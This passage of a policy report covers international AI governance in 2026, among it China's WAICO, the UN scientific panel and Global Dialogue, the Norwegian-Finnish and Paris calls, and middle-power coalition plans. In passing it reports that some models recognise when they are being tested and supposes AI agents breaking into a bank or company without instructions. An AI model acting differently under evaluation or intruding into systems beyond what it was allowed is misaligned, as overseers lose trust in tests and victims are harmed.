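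Critics think the openness serves to spread Chinese rules. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, writing in the CEIAS collection, argues that institutions influence governments by training their officials and setting technical standards, until one country's methods look normal. He expects WAICO to make state control of information more acceptable, at the expense of human rights. Basu worries that a Chinese language model might censor material on the right to protest wherever people use it. Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove some of this censorship if they notice it and have the skill and the computers.

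Both camps may be paying too much attention to WAICO. Blablová expects norms to spread with Chinese models and infrastructure rather than through documents. In her view, WAICO mostly brings together projects that China was already running with individual countries. If she is right, a country could adopt Chinese standards without joining, because its developers build on Qwen. Some Indian start-ups already do something like this, starting on American models and later switching to Chinese ones to save money, although their government did not join.

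Some evidence also suggests that members won't simply follow China. Basu notes that about a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy on internet governance never won developing countries as a whole over to a state-controlled internet. Many of them took Chinese equipment and still wanted some human rights protections. The same could easily happen with AI, though a country whose schools and tax office run on one supplier's models has less freedom to disagree with that supplier's government.

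The charge that WAICO competes with the UN is harder to support. WAICO operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global, but its agreement makes support for the UN a priority, and China has long preferred the UN to smaller Western-led groups. Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree on positions with friendly states and then promote them at the UN, which already has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI. WAICO would be useful to China as a caucus, but it is too small to claim to speak for the world. Even if all 38 members voted together in the General Assembly, they would need 59 more votes for a simple majority of its 193 members.

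### The Secretary-General in Shanghai

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and spoke at the conference the next day. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. He also said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies." China's foreign ministry mentioned his presence in its short account of the ceremony, and Xinhua placed his remarks directly after a passage on China's contribution to fair governance.

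His words were more guarded than that treatment implies. He called WAICO a natural development of a Chinese initiative, which describes where it came from and was also a courtesy to his hosts. His demand that every nation have a seat supports the UN's own forum, where every nation has one, at least as well as it supports WAICO. In Caixin Global's longer account, he praised China's open-source models but also warned that AI could destabilise global security and widen the gap between rich and poor. He asked for common standards on testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability, which are much closer to AI safety than WAICO's own priorities.

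The critics in the CEIAS collection don't discuss the Secretary-General's visit, but they might interpret it in light of Caster's argument that China tries to co-opt the parts of the UN system in which only governments have a say. If he had stayed away, China would not have had a photograph of him there, but he would also have snubbed 29 member states, most of them poor, at an event about their access to technology.

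### Members that also joined something else

At least 13 of the 37 named members take part in other international AI projects, several of which are Western-led. These members include Kenya and the seven ASEAN states. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD hosts. Georgia was among the first states to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention, in September 2024.

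Serbia is also a candidate to join the EU. If it joins, it will have to apply the AI Act, including to any Chinese models offered there. Caster called Serbia's WAICO membership a wake-up call for Europe and urged Europeans to watch which countries followed. Georgia, another EU candidate, had already signed by the time CEIAS published his comment.

Kazakhstan has the most affiliations. It has signed on to WAICO, Pax Silica and the Norwegian-Finnish call on AI. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution, and spoke of a chance to move beyond zero-sum competition. He also proposed a "digital bridge" with China. This is a sensible policy for a country that lies between Russia and China and sells minerals to everyone, and it has almost no downside while none of these projects requires its members to choose between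 them. The State Department's draft letter against combining Pax Silica with rival projects could change that, and Kazakhstan would be an obvious first test of whether Washington would act on it.

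## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, opposed by the United States

António Guterres opened the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva ten days before he watched 29 states sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Any UN member can attend the dialogue, and a panel of 40 scientists supplies it with evidence. The United States opposed both the dialogue and the panel, so they show how far a global initiative can get when the country with most of the leading developers objects. They also help to show whether smaller bodies such as WAICO support the UN's work or draw governments away from it.

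### One panel and one forum

The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to write a yearly report that brings together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report has to be useful to policymakers without prescribing policy, so the panel can tell governments that a safeguard often fails but not which law to pass. The panel can also issue shorter briefs, but it has no power to demand documents from a company or to test a model. Neither body may deal with military AI.

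The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of up to two days a year for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, have the harder job of getting governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement in which governments promised to create the scientific panel and the Dialogue. The General Assembly can use the same review to decide whether the two bodies continue.

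The Secretary-General held an open call and recommended 40 people for three-year terms on the panel. Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two of those chosen could share a nationality or an affiliation. The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

The United States let the resolution itself pass without a vote. At the same meeting it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It could evidently have done the same with the AI resolution.

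The United States voted against the list of 40 panel members when it reached the General Assembly in February. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote, so about 61% of the membership voted in favour.

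The American representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

This is a weak objection to the panel, which can't regulate anything. It applies better to the Dialogue, because governments could later turn common understandings into rules. But the United States counts human rights among the UN's core missions, and they are also one of the Dialogue's topics.

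Few of the replies addressed the UN's mandate. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said developing countries needed a fair part in shaping AI governance and regretted that the matter had gone to a vote. Spain argued that no state could build the necessary rules alone. The EU welcomed the panel in a statement that 15 other countries joined, including Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea. Britain asked the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and settle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. China wanted them to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

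Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian expert on it, who Ukraine said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The official summary gives no reason for Tunisia's abstention or Paraguay's vote.

America's closest allies thus declined to follow it, though the vote cost them almost nothing.

### Americans who take part anyway

Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer are the panel's two members from the United States. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, also live there and teach at Carnegie Mellon University and Princeton, respectively. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government, so the American vote did not remove them.

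US opposition may have affected the panel's funding. Under the resolution, the UN was to support both bodies from existing resources and voluntary donations. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and one private donor, the American Omidyar Network Fund.

### What the scientists reported

The panel first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Ressa told reporters that the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). She summarized them: "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed."

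The report covers topics from crop forecasts to deepfakes, and several findings bear directly on safety testing. Companies largely design the tests of their own models, and government experts see mostly the results that developers choose to share. Developers have begun to hold back models that exceed their own risk thresholds, but no outsider verifies those thresholds. Some models can recognise when they are being tested. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that few measure their own effects.

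A yearly report goes out of date quickly in this field. The panel put the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test with 2,500 questions, at 45%. In November Anthropic reported 74% for Claude Fable 5.2, though the model used tools, so the scores may not be strictly comparable. The panel plans to publish briefs between its annual reports on subjects such as child safety and the environment, but so far it has not named frontier model testing as one of them.

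There is no public record of a developer giving the panel confidential information. The panel's job is to synthesise existing research, so it had little reason to ask for any. It relied on what the companies had already published about their own practices, such as Anthropic's technical report on Mythos and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A few members have industry experience. Joëlle Barral works at Google DeepMind and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business, but they too serve as individuals.

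No developer has said that it changed a model, a safeguard or a release because of the report. That would have been surprising after five months, especially as the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs feared recommendations would politicise the evidence.

Technology companies have joined a different UN project, the AI for Good Global Commission, which began work in July. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Its priority is to widen access for the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the commission's mandate as practical rather than regulatory and reports complaints that it has no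 members from civil society. Companies can support wider access, which also brings them customers, without discussing their safeguards.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 UN members attended, but the United Nations counts delegations from 163 countries. More than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

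The United States took part despite its vote against the panel. It sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In *The Internet Had a North Star*, Komaitis (2026) complains that the United States and China both attended but were reluctant to commit to anything collective.

The other participants disagreed about priorities. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that in more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' preference also shaped WAICO, and it makes agreement on limits for developers unlikely at the Dialogue.

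The main written result is a non-binding 18-page summary that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence", including AI's promise for development and the divides in computing power, data and skills. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points to the difficulty behind such broad language: the UN's legitimacy comes from including everyone, but that makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum.

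A more practical idea was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives instead of replacing them. Costa Rica suggested that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. They would agree on terms, make their risk categories and documents comparable, report incidents in compatible formats and evaluate models in several languages. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes this as achievable because the steps are technical, but accepts that it could not constrain the United States or China. It could still spare a developer in Nairobi or Bogotá from having to prove the same thing to each regulator in a different way.

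Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. His successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, which the Assembly created, but could give it less attention.

### The other scientific report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which is older than the UN panel and has a narrower subject. The governments at Britain's Bletchley summit commissioned it in 2023.

| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
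|---|---|---|
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Authors | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed | More than 100 experts under Bengio |
| Governments' role | May nominate candidates; the Assembly appoints | Each backer nominates an adviser |
| Secretariat | UN technology office | UK AI Security Institute |
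| Latest report | July 2026 | February 2026 |

Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Its backers included Britain and China. The United States had supported the first full edition, in January 2025, but Bengio confirmed that it did not back the second. American researchers still contributed, including Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment.

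The American government withheld its support from a British-run report as well as from the UN panel, so its objection can't be only to the UN. Neither project seems to have suffered much scientifically, because the authors work mostly from published research.

There is stronger evidence that the Safety Report has influenced rules for developers. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July meeting of policy experts, without naming the speakers, at which participants noted that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. California's incident-reporting rules also draw on the Safety Report, along with a report the state commissioned. Leading American developers must obey the Californian rules, although their federal government no longer backs the Safety Report. It is hard to say how different the rules would have been without the Safety Report, since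 much of the underlying research was already public.

### A declaration the United States did sign

The United States does endorse some international texts on AI. Later in February 2026 it joined the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley. When India published the text, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including China, Britain and the EU. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris.

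The New Delhi text is voluntary and deals mostly with spreading AI's benefits through wider access to computing, training and shared tools. It also calls for secure and trustworthy AI, but sets no threshold at which a developer should stop and requires no tests. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

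Neither the declaration nor the UN panel's reports are legally binding, so fear of legal obligations cannot explain why the United States accepted the declaration and opposed the panel. A likelier reason is that the declaration was finished once governments had endorsed it, whereas the panel and the Dialogue meet every year and could gradually lead to more demands.

Campaigners were disappointed, and Global Partners Digital's *The AI Governance Void* (2026) describes coming away from the summit in India unsure where progress on safe and accountable AI could realistically happen next. American and Indian developers did make voluntary promises at the summit to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Those promises are closer to the International Network's testing work than anything in the governments' declaration.

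### What Washington and Beijing discuss alone

The two governments that could give orders to the leading developers have started to talk directly about AI. After presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI under human control.

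Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement. If the agreement holds, it covers a subject that the UN panel and Dialogue are not allowed to address.

The United States and China can hold these talks without other countries. A deal between them to test models before release would cover every leading developer, while the 117 votes in New York cover none of them. Other countries could benefit from the deal without contributing, but they would have no say in it. The two powers might decide, for example, that it is safest to keep their best models from everyone else, as the United States briefly did with Mythos and Fable in June.

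So far the two governments have published no tests, risk thresholds or reporting rules, which leaves other bodies plenty to do, most clearly on incidents. If an American company's agent broke into a Brazilian bank, Brazil would not necessarily hear of it through a channel between Washington and Beijing. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, argued in New Delhi that coordinated transparency and incident reporting were the most important infrastructure to build now. The OECD is working on a common reporting framework that could grow into an international response centre.

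American and Chinese officials are unlikely to trust each other's test results, but they might more easily accept a testing method that Singapore or the International Network had already tried. There is no sign that either government has asked for such a method.

Participants in the July meeting doubted that the General Assembly would produce much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing bodies rather than create new ones.

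### Four links between the UN and smaller bodies

Shared evidence is the most useful link between the UN panel and other AI safety bodies. The panel's July report cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main points, including governments' dilemma of acting on thin evidence or waiting until it is too late. It also cites research from Britain's AI Security Institute on simulated cyberattacks. A small body with good testers can therefore get its findings to every government in the UN without admitting them as members.

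The bodies also share people. Bengio, who founded the Montreal institute Mila, leads both scientific reports and helped write the EU's Code of Practice. Of the nine countries in the International Network of AI safety institutes, all except Kenya have a national on the UN panel. So do eight of WAICO's 37 named members, including China, Brazil and Pakistan. Shared members make it easier to avoid duplicate work, but they also mean that when the two reports agree, as they often do, the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first.

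Competing texts have not stopped some countries from working with both the UN and the United States. On 25 and 26 June, ten days before the Dialogue, the United States held a summit for Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative, where it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Costa Rica, which had helped to negotiate the UN resolution, and El Salvador, which was about to co-chair the meeting in Geneva, both joined Pax Silica at the summit. They evidently saw no contradiction, though the State Department's draft letter could still force them to choose.

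Competition for officials' time is harder to avoid. Between 15 June and 25 July 2026, a government following AI policy could have sent people to the G7 summit in France, Pax Silica in Washington, three overlapping UN events in Geneva, the Shanghai conference and a series of Asia-Pacific meetings in China. A ministry with two AI specialists can't staff all of these, though the United States can. The UN panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

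The Assembly deliberately scheduled the Dialogue alongside an existing UN summit, which saves airfares but forces small delegations to divide between the two events. About 30 UN members sent no delegation to Geneva, by the UN's count, though nobody has shown that the crowded calendar was the reason. The second Dialogue will be on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, where almost every government already has diplomats, though few of those diplomats specialise in AI.

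## The Norwegian-Finnish call and plans for a middle-power coalition

The UN's scientific panel is not allowed to recommend policy, and agreements that governments reach at the Global Dialogue do not bind companies. On 21 September 2026, at UN headquarters in New York, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal for stronger measures. Together with 20 other leaders, they asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the idea of an international institution to oversee them. Some researchers want to go further and build a standing coalition of countries without frontier developers. Others think such a coalition would waste those countries' influence.

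### Three demands and 22 signatures

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
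3. UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The leaders want mandatory tests, but they address that demand to the companies and don't promise a law to enforce it. They also leave the hardest details for later. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the text sets no thresholds and creates no agency.

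Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The United States proposed it in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union joined. But an AI agency without the United States and China would have almost no frontier developers to inspect.

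The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eight of the 20 countries belong to the EU, including Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. Australia, Canada, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed, as did Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, which are members of China's WAICO.

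The United States, China, Britain, Japan, India and South Korea were not among the first signatories. Sweden and Lithuania were also missing, although they cooperate with Norway and Finland on digital policy. France was not on the first list either, and reports disagree on whether it has signed since.

### Why the leaders did not ask for a pause

Earlier in September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Støre said that warnings from people at AI companies had prompted the initiative. The governments nevertheless asked for less than some of the developers had.

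Støre and Stubb do not seem to have explained publicly why they did not call for a pause. One likely reason is that a pause would have required action only from the United States and China, whose presidents were due to meet three days later. Some countries might also have refused to sign. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country wanted to harness AI and guard against its risks, and the call itself warns against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. In addition, no institution could yet check whether a developer had stopped. The third demand leaves room for a pause later, because states that met after a model crossed a threshold could discuss one.

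Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, thought the approach too slow, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said politicians were losing control of the companies, not of the technology, and that the companies could carry on for years while governments negotiated a global agreement. He said the EU and the United States could instead enforce European law and existing laws against hacking now. He expected the recklessness to end quickly if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

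Spielkamp is right that the EU did not need a new institution to act. Prison is a less realistic threat, because laws against hacking usually require intent, which is hard to prove when an AI agent broke into a system without instructions. Governments can also enforce and negotiate at the same time, as the Commission did when it signed the call while questioning developers under the AI Act. Most of the other signatories have no comparable law to enforce.

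### From New York to Paris

António Guterres welcomed the call on the day it appeared. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel simultaneously released a brief on AI safety and loss of human control, and that Guterres encouraged frontier developers and safety institutes to work with the panel. The Security Council discussed AI two days later. By the end of October, more than 30 leaders had endorsed the call.

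The main follow-up came from France. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, some by video. They included the leaders of Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway, the US Treasury secretary, and executives from seven AI companies. The meeting ended with a declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the September call among the efforts it builds on.

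Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers promised to:

- disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks
- help qualified independent experts evaluate the models
- set up ways to shut the models down
- strengthen internal oversight

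Governments promised to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders. All the signatories agreed to work towards a common evaluation framework that draws on the International Network of AI safety institutes. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in one public collection.

Much of this repeats what OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had already accepted in the EU's Code of Practice. The public collection would go further, because most of what developers send to the EU's AI Office is confidential. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gives no timetable or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement power.

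Britain and Japan, which had not signed in September, offered their testing institutes' expertise at the Paris meeting. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, added that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. By early December there was no sign that any developer had changed a model because of either text, or that UN members had begun negotiating an international institution.

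### Making developers pass a test to enter the market

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for middle powers to use their markets to make testing compulsory. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU would admit a frontier model to their markets only after tests before release and an independent audit. LaForge and Orr want the coalition to agree on an agenda, including red lines that no developer may cross, in time for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

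The proposed coalition would appeal to developers mainly because all its members would accept a single test. The members would gain bargaining power because together they could deny developers access to a larger market. The EU's market is already large enough that leaving it could cost a developer more than the maximum fine. But the EU produces roughly three-fifths of the coalition's combined economic output, so the other five countries would add to its bargaining power without doubling it.

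They would also have to pass the necessary laws. India and Japan have chosen light rules to avoid slowing innovation. South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026, and Brazil's general AI bill has been before its legislature for more than three years.

Even with the laws in place, each member would be tempted to admit a model early. If Japan kept a new model out until it had passed an audit, Japanese companies would have to wait while their competitors elsewhere used it. A country that admitted the model early would give its own companies an advantage and still benefit from any safeguards that the others obtained. This is the free-rider problem in Barrett's model of treaties, and the precedents that LaForge and Orr cite, which are nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy, do not remove it. In climate policy, the Kyoto Protocol failed largely for lack of enforcement.

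### Building a frontier model together

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) wants middle powers to develop AI together before they try to govern it. A coalition with its own frontier model would depend less on American goodwill. Its testers could also study the model from training onwards, and nobody could refuse them access.

In a June 2026 interview with Reed, a podcast host, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, described how such a project might work. Governments would pay for a company that resembled a private AI developer, hire leading engineers, give them a lot of computing power and not interfere in their work. Each country would appoint one person to translate between its politicians and the engineers. Treasuries would have to treat the cost like that of a warplane, which a country buys because it wants to have one, not because it expects to earn money.

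Cost is the obvious obstacle, since even the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" are small next to American companies' investments. Leicht also expects the United States to resist, perhaps with tariffs, a halt to intelligence sharing, or a block on Nvidia's chips. The coalition would probably have to threaten to cut off chipmaking supplies in return. He concludes that the project probably won't happen. As a fallback, he suggests that countries specialise in whatever will stay scarce once AI makes intelligence abundant, although the United States would then have a reason to build up its own production and cut them out.

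The project would have mixed effects on safety. It would give middle powers their own experts and a model they could restrain by law. It would also add a competitor to a race that many already consider too fast, and a government that had spent tens of billions on catching up might hesitate to delay releasing its own model.

### Supply chains as leverage

Middle powers already control some of what American developers need, such as Taiwan's chips and the machines from the Dutch company ASML that print them. How useful these chokepoints are depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) lays out four scenarios based on how fast frontier AI progresses and on the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the top models are than cheap or freely downloadable ones.

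In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. Leading developers find ways to stop distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. The United States also keeps its lead in chips. American security agencies then have the motive and the means to keep the best systems at home, as they briefly did in June 2026. Allies may lobby for privileged access for their governments, but the public gets little. Some middle powers can best protect themselves by controlling something the United States cannot easily replace.

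The other three scenarios follow from the same two variables. Slow progress and a large gap would naturally lead to "Tiered Access". The best models would still be worth restricting, and a country's position would depend on which tier it could negotiate, but it would have more time to negotiate or catch up. Fast progress and a small gap would lead to "Transform or Die", in which powerful AI is cheap almost everywhere and countries that reorganise their economies around it outpace those that do not. Slow progress and a small gap would lead to "Adopt for Advantage", in which nobody can withhold much and the gains go to whoever uses ordinary AI best.

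The present looks like a mixture of these scenarios. Progress is fast, but the best free Chinese models are only some months behind. That gap is large for hacking tools but small for office work. Winter-Levy expects the world to move between scenarios and considers chokepoints valuable in almost all of them.

These chokepoints are valuable mainly for keeping access to AI, though, and it is less clear that a coalition could use them to make AI safer. A government that threatened to withhold chipmaking machines over a missing safety test might not be able to repeat the threat when its own access was at stake. The threat would also work slowly, since data centres would keep running on the chips they had. And few countries hold a chokepoint. The Netherlands signed the September call, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were not among the first signatories, and Taiwan relies on the United States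 for its defence.

### Sharing tests and incident reports

The cheapest plan is for governments to pool what they learn. LaForge and Orr suggest joint funding for safety institutes, shared testing facilities, and a common system for monitoring and reporting incidents. A small country could then use equipment and staff it could not afford alone. A developer would deal with one team of testers, which might make it more willing to hand over a model early. If an AI agent broke into a Canadian company, officials in Kenya could learn how it got in before the same thing happened there.

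This plan threatens nobody's market or chip supply, so it is also the least likely to provoke Washington. But developers may share less if they know a report will reach 20 governments. And as in the International Network, most members could do little more than publish what they found.

### Leicht's case against rules from outside

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht objects to the goal most of these plans share. He argues that countries without developers were never likely to have much influence on how Americans build AI, and that they now have almost none. He is addressing mainly AI safety campaigners, who he thinks should stop trying to influence the United States through middle powers.

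Leicht's main example is the EU. He calls the safety chapter of its Code of Practice a very effective tool, but expects that any developer that finds it burdensome will ask the US government for help, and that the EU will back down. He doubts that the Code achieves enough beyond California's law to justify the effort. He also thinks foreign rules work best when few politicians notice them. EU officials could build up data protection law quietly, and companies had adapted before much opposition formed. AI now gets attention from presidents, so opposition starts earlier.

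Leicht wrote this before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The Commission fined Google under another law despite threats from Washington, but it has yet to penalise a developer over AI safety, where Leicht expects it to give way.

Leicht's point about retaliation is strong, because the United States can restrict chips, cloud services and the models themselves. But restraint offers limited protection. Britain had no power to fine American developers, and it still lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June, along with every other foreign country. A government might reasonably conclude that it should build some leverage anyway, though Leicht would want it to save that leverage for its own needs.

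Leicht's argument centres on national interest. A country that uses its influence in Washington to push for frontier safety rules bears the whole burden, while others get most of the benefit. He thinks campaigners who recommend this lose the trust of their own governments. He adds that opponents in the United States can dismiss safety rules as "European-style". Members of Congress have still proposed three bills on frontier AI, but those bills may lose votes because of the label.

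The best reply is that some safety rules serve a country's own interests. Leicht himself expects AI misuse to harm middle powers earliest and most dramatically, because they are rich targets with weaker defences. He infers that they should pay for better defences, since they cannot regulate the models, but this is too hasty. A safeguard that stops a model from helping criminals protects Norwegian hospitals as well as American ones, and defenders can learn from a test before release what to prepare for. Wong gave much the same reason for signing in September, saying that the risks cross borders and so the safeguards need international cooperation.

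Leicht's alternative is still worthwhile. He wants middle powers to strengthen their defences against misuse and to prepare for AI that replaces workers. The United States could tax its AI companies and share the proceeds, but a country whose workers had been replaced by American AI could not tax those companies' American profits. He also worries that the uneven spread of advanced AI could restart dormant conflicts, and that governments under threat might use their place in the chip supply chain to try to halt AI development. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that the race middle powers can win is to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies.

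None of this rules out shared testing, because a government that uses AI in its tax office needs to know how the AI can fail. The conflict is sharper for campaign groups with a dozen staff than for governments. Leicht also allows that countries that first made themselves stronger might one day have a real say in how others build AI.

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Part of this dispute is about what middle powers have done so far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) collects the facts for the EU and 19 others: Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. None hosts a frontier developer by the study's definition, which depends on training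 compute. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere fall below the threshold.

The researchers chose the sample for regional spread and for the languages they could read, so it does not represent all middle powers. In June and July 2026 they searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions in four areas:

- assessment of large-scale risks
- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them
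- bans, and monitoring for breaches
- reports of serious incidents

They recorded each provision's legal status separately from the force of its wording, because a strategy can contain the word "must" without binding anyone. They also recorded when a complete search of an area found nothing. In total, they recorded 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. Claude Opus, an AI model, helped extract about 80% of these records, and a researcher checked every field against the original text.

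Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas. They include Germany, which does so only through EU law, and Chile, whose provisions are all in a bill that has not passed. Only 85 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of them, and ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

The gap between activity and obligation is widest in evaluation, where the researchers found 136 provisions but only six binding ones. According to the study's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU puts a binding evaluation duty on model developers, though the detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a possible exception. Under 90 of the 136 provisions, organisations can or must test their own systems. Most provisions do not specify what result would count as a failure.

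These findings support Leicht in one respect. Schwab and colleagues observe that middle powers have already made the change he recommends, since most of their rules concern the organisations that use AI. However, the study can't measure retaliation or show that rules for developers would fail, because almost nobody outside the EU has tried such rules.

The figures may make some countries look more passive than they are. The researchers based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, a choice that favours the EU. They also recorded what texts require rather than what people do. A Japanese expert told them that companies treat ministry guidance as an order. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk losing its licence.

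The study's sample includes seven of the original September signatories: Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Their leaders called for mandatory tests, but none of the seven had passed a law requiring developers to test models. They also called for shared incident reports, although Canada, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates had no relevant domestic duty to report incidents. South Africa had no provisions in any of the four areas.

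### What a coalition could align and what it would have to create

The same data show that some pieces already exist in several countries and mainly need a common form, so a coalition could start there. Other pieces exist almost nowhere.

| Subject | Could align now | Would have to create |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Methods and report formats | Pass marks and a legal duty on developers |
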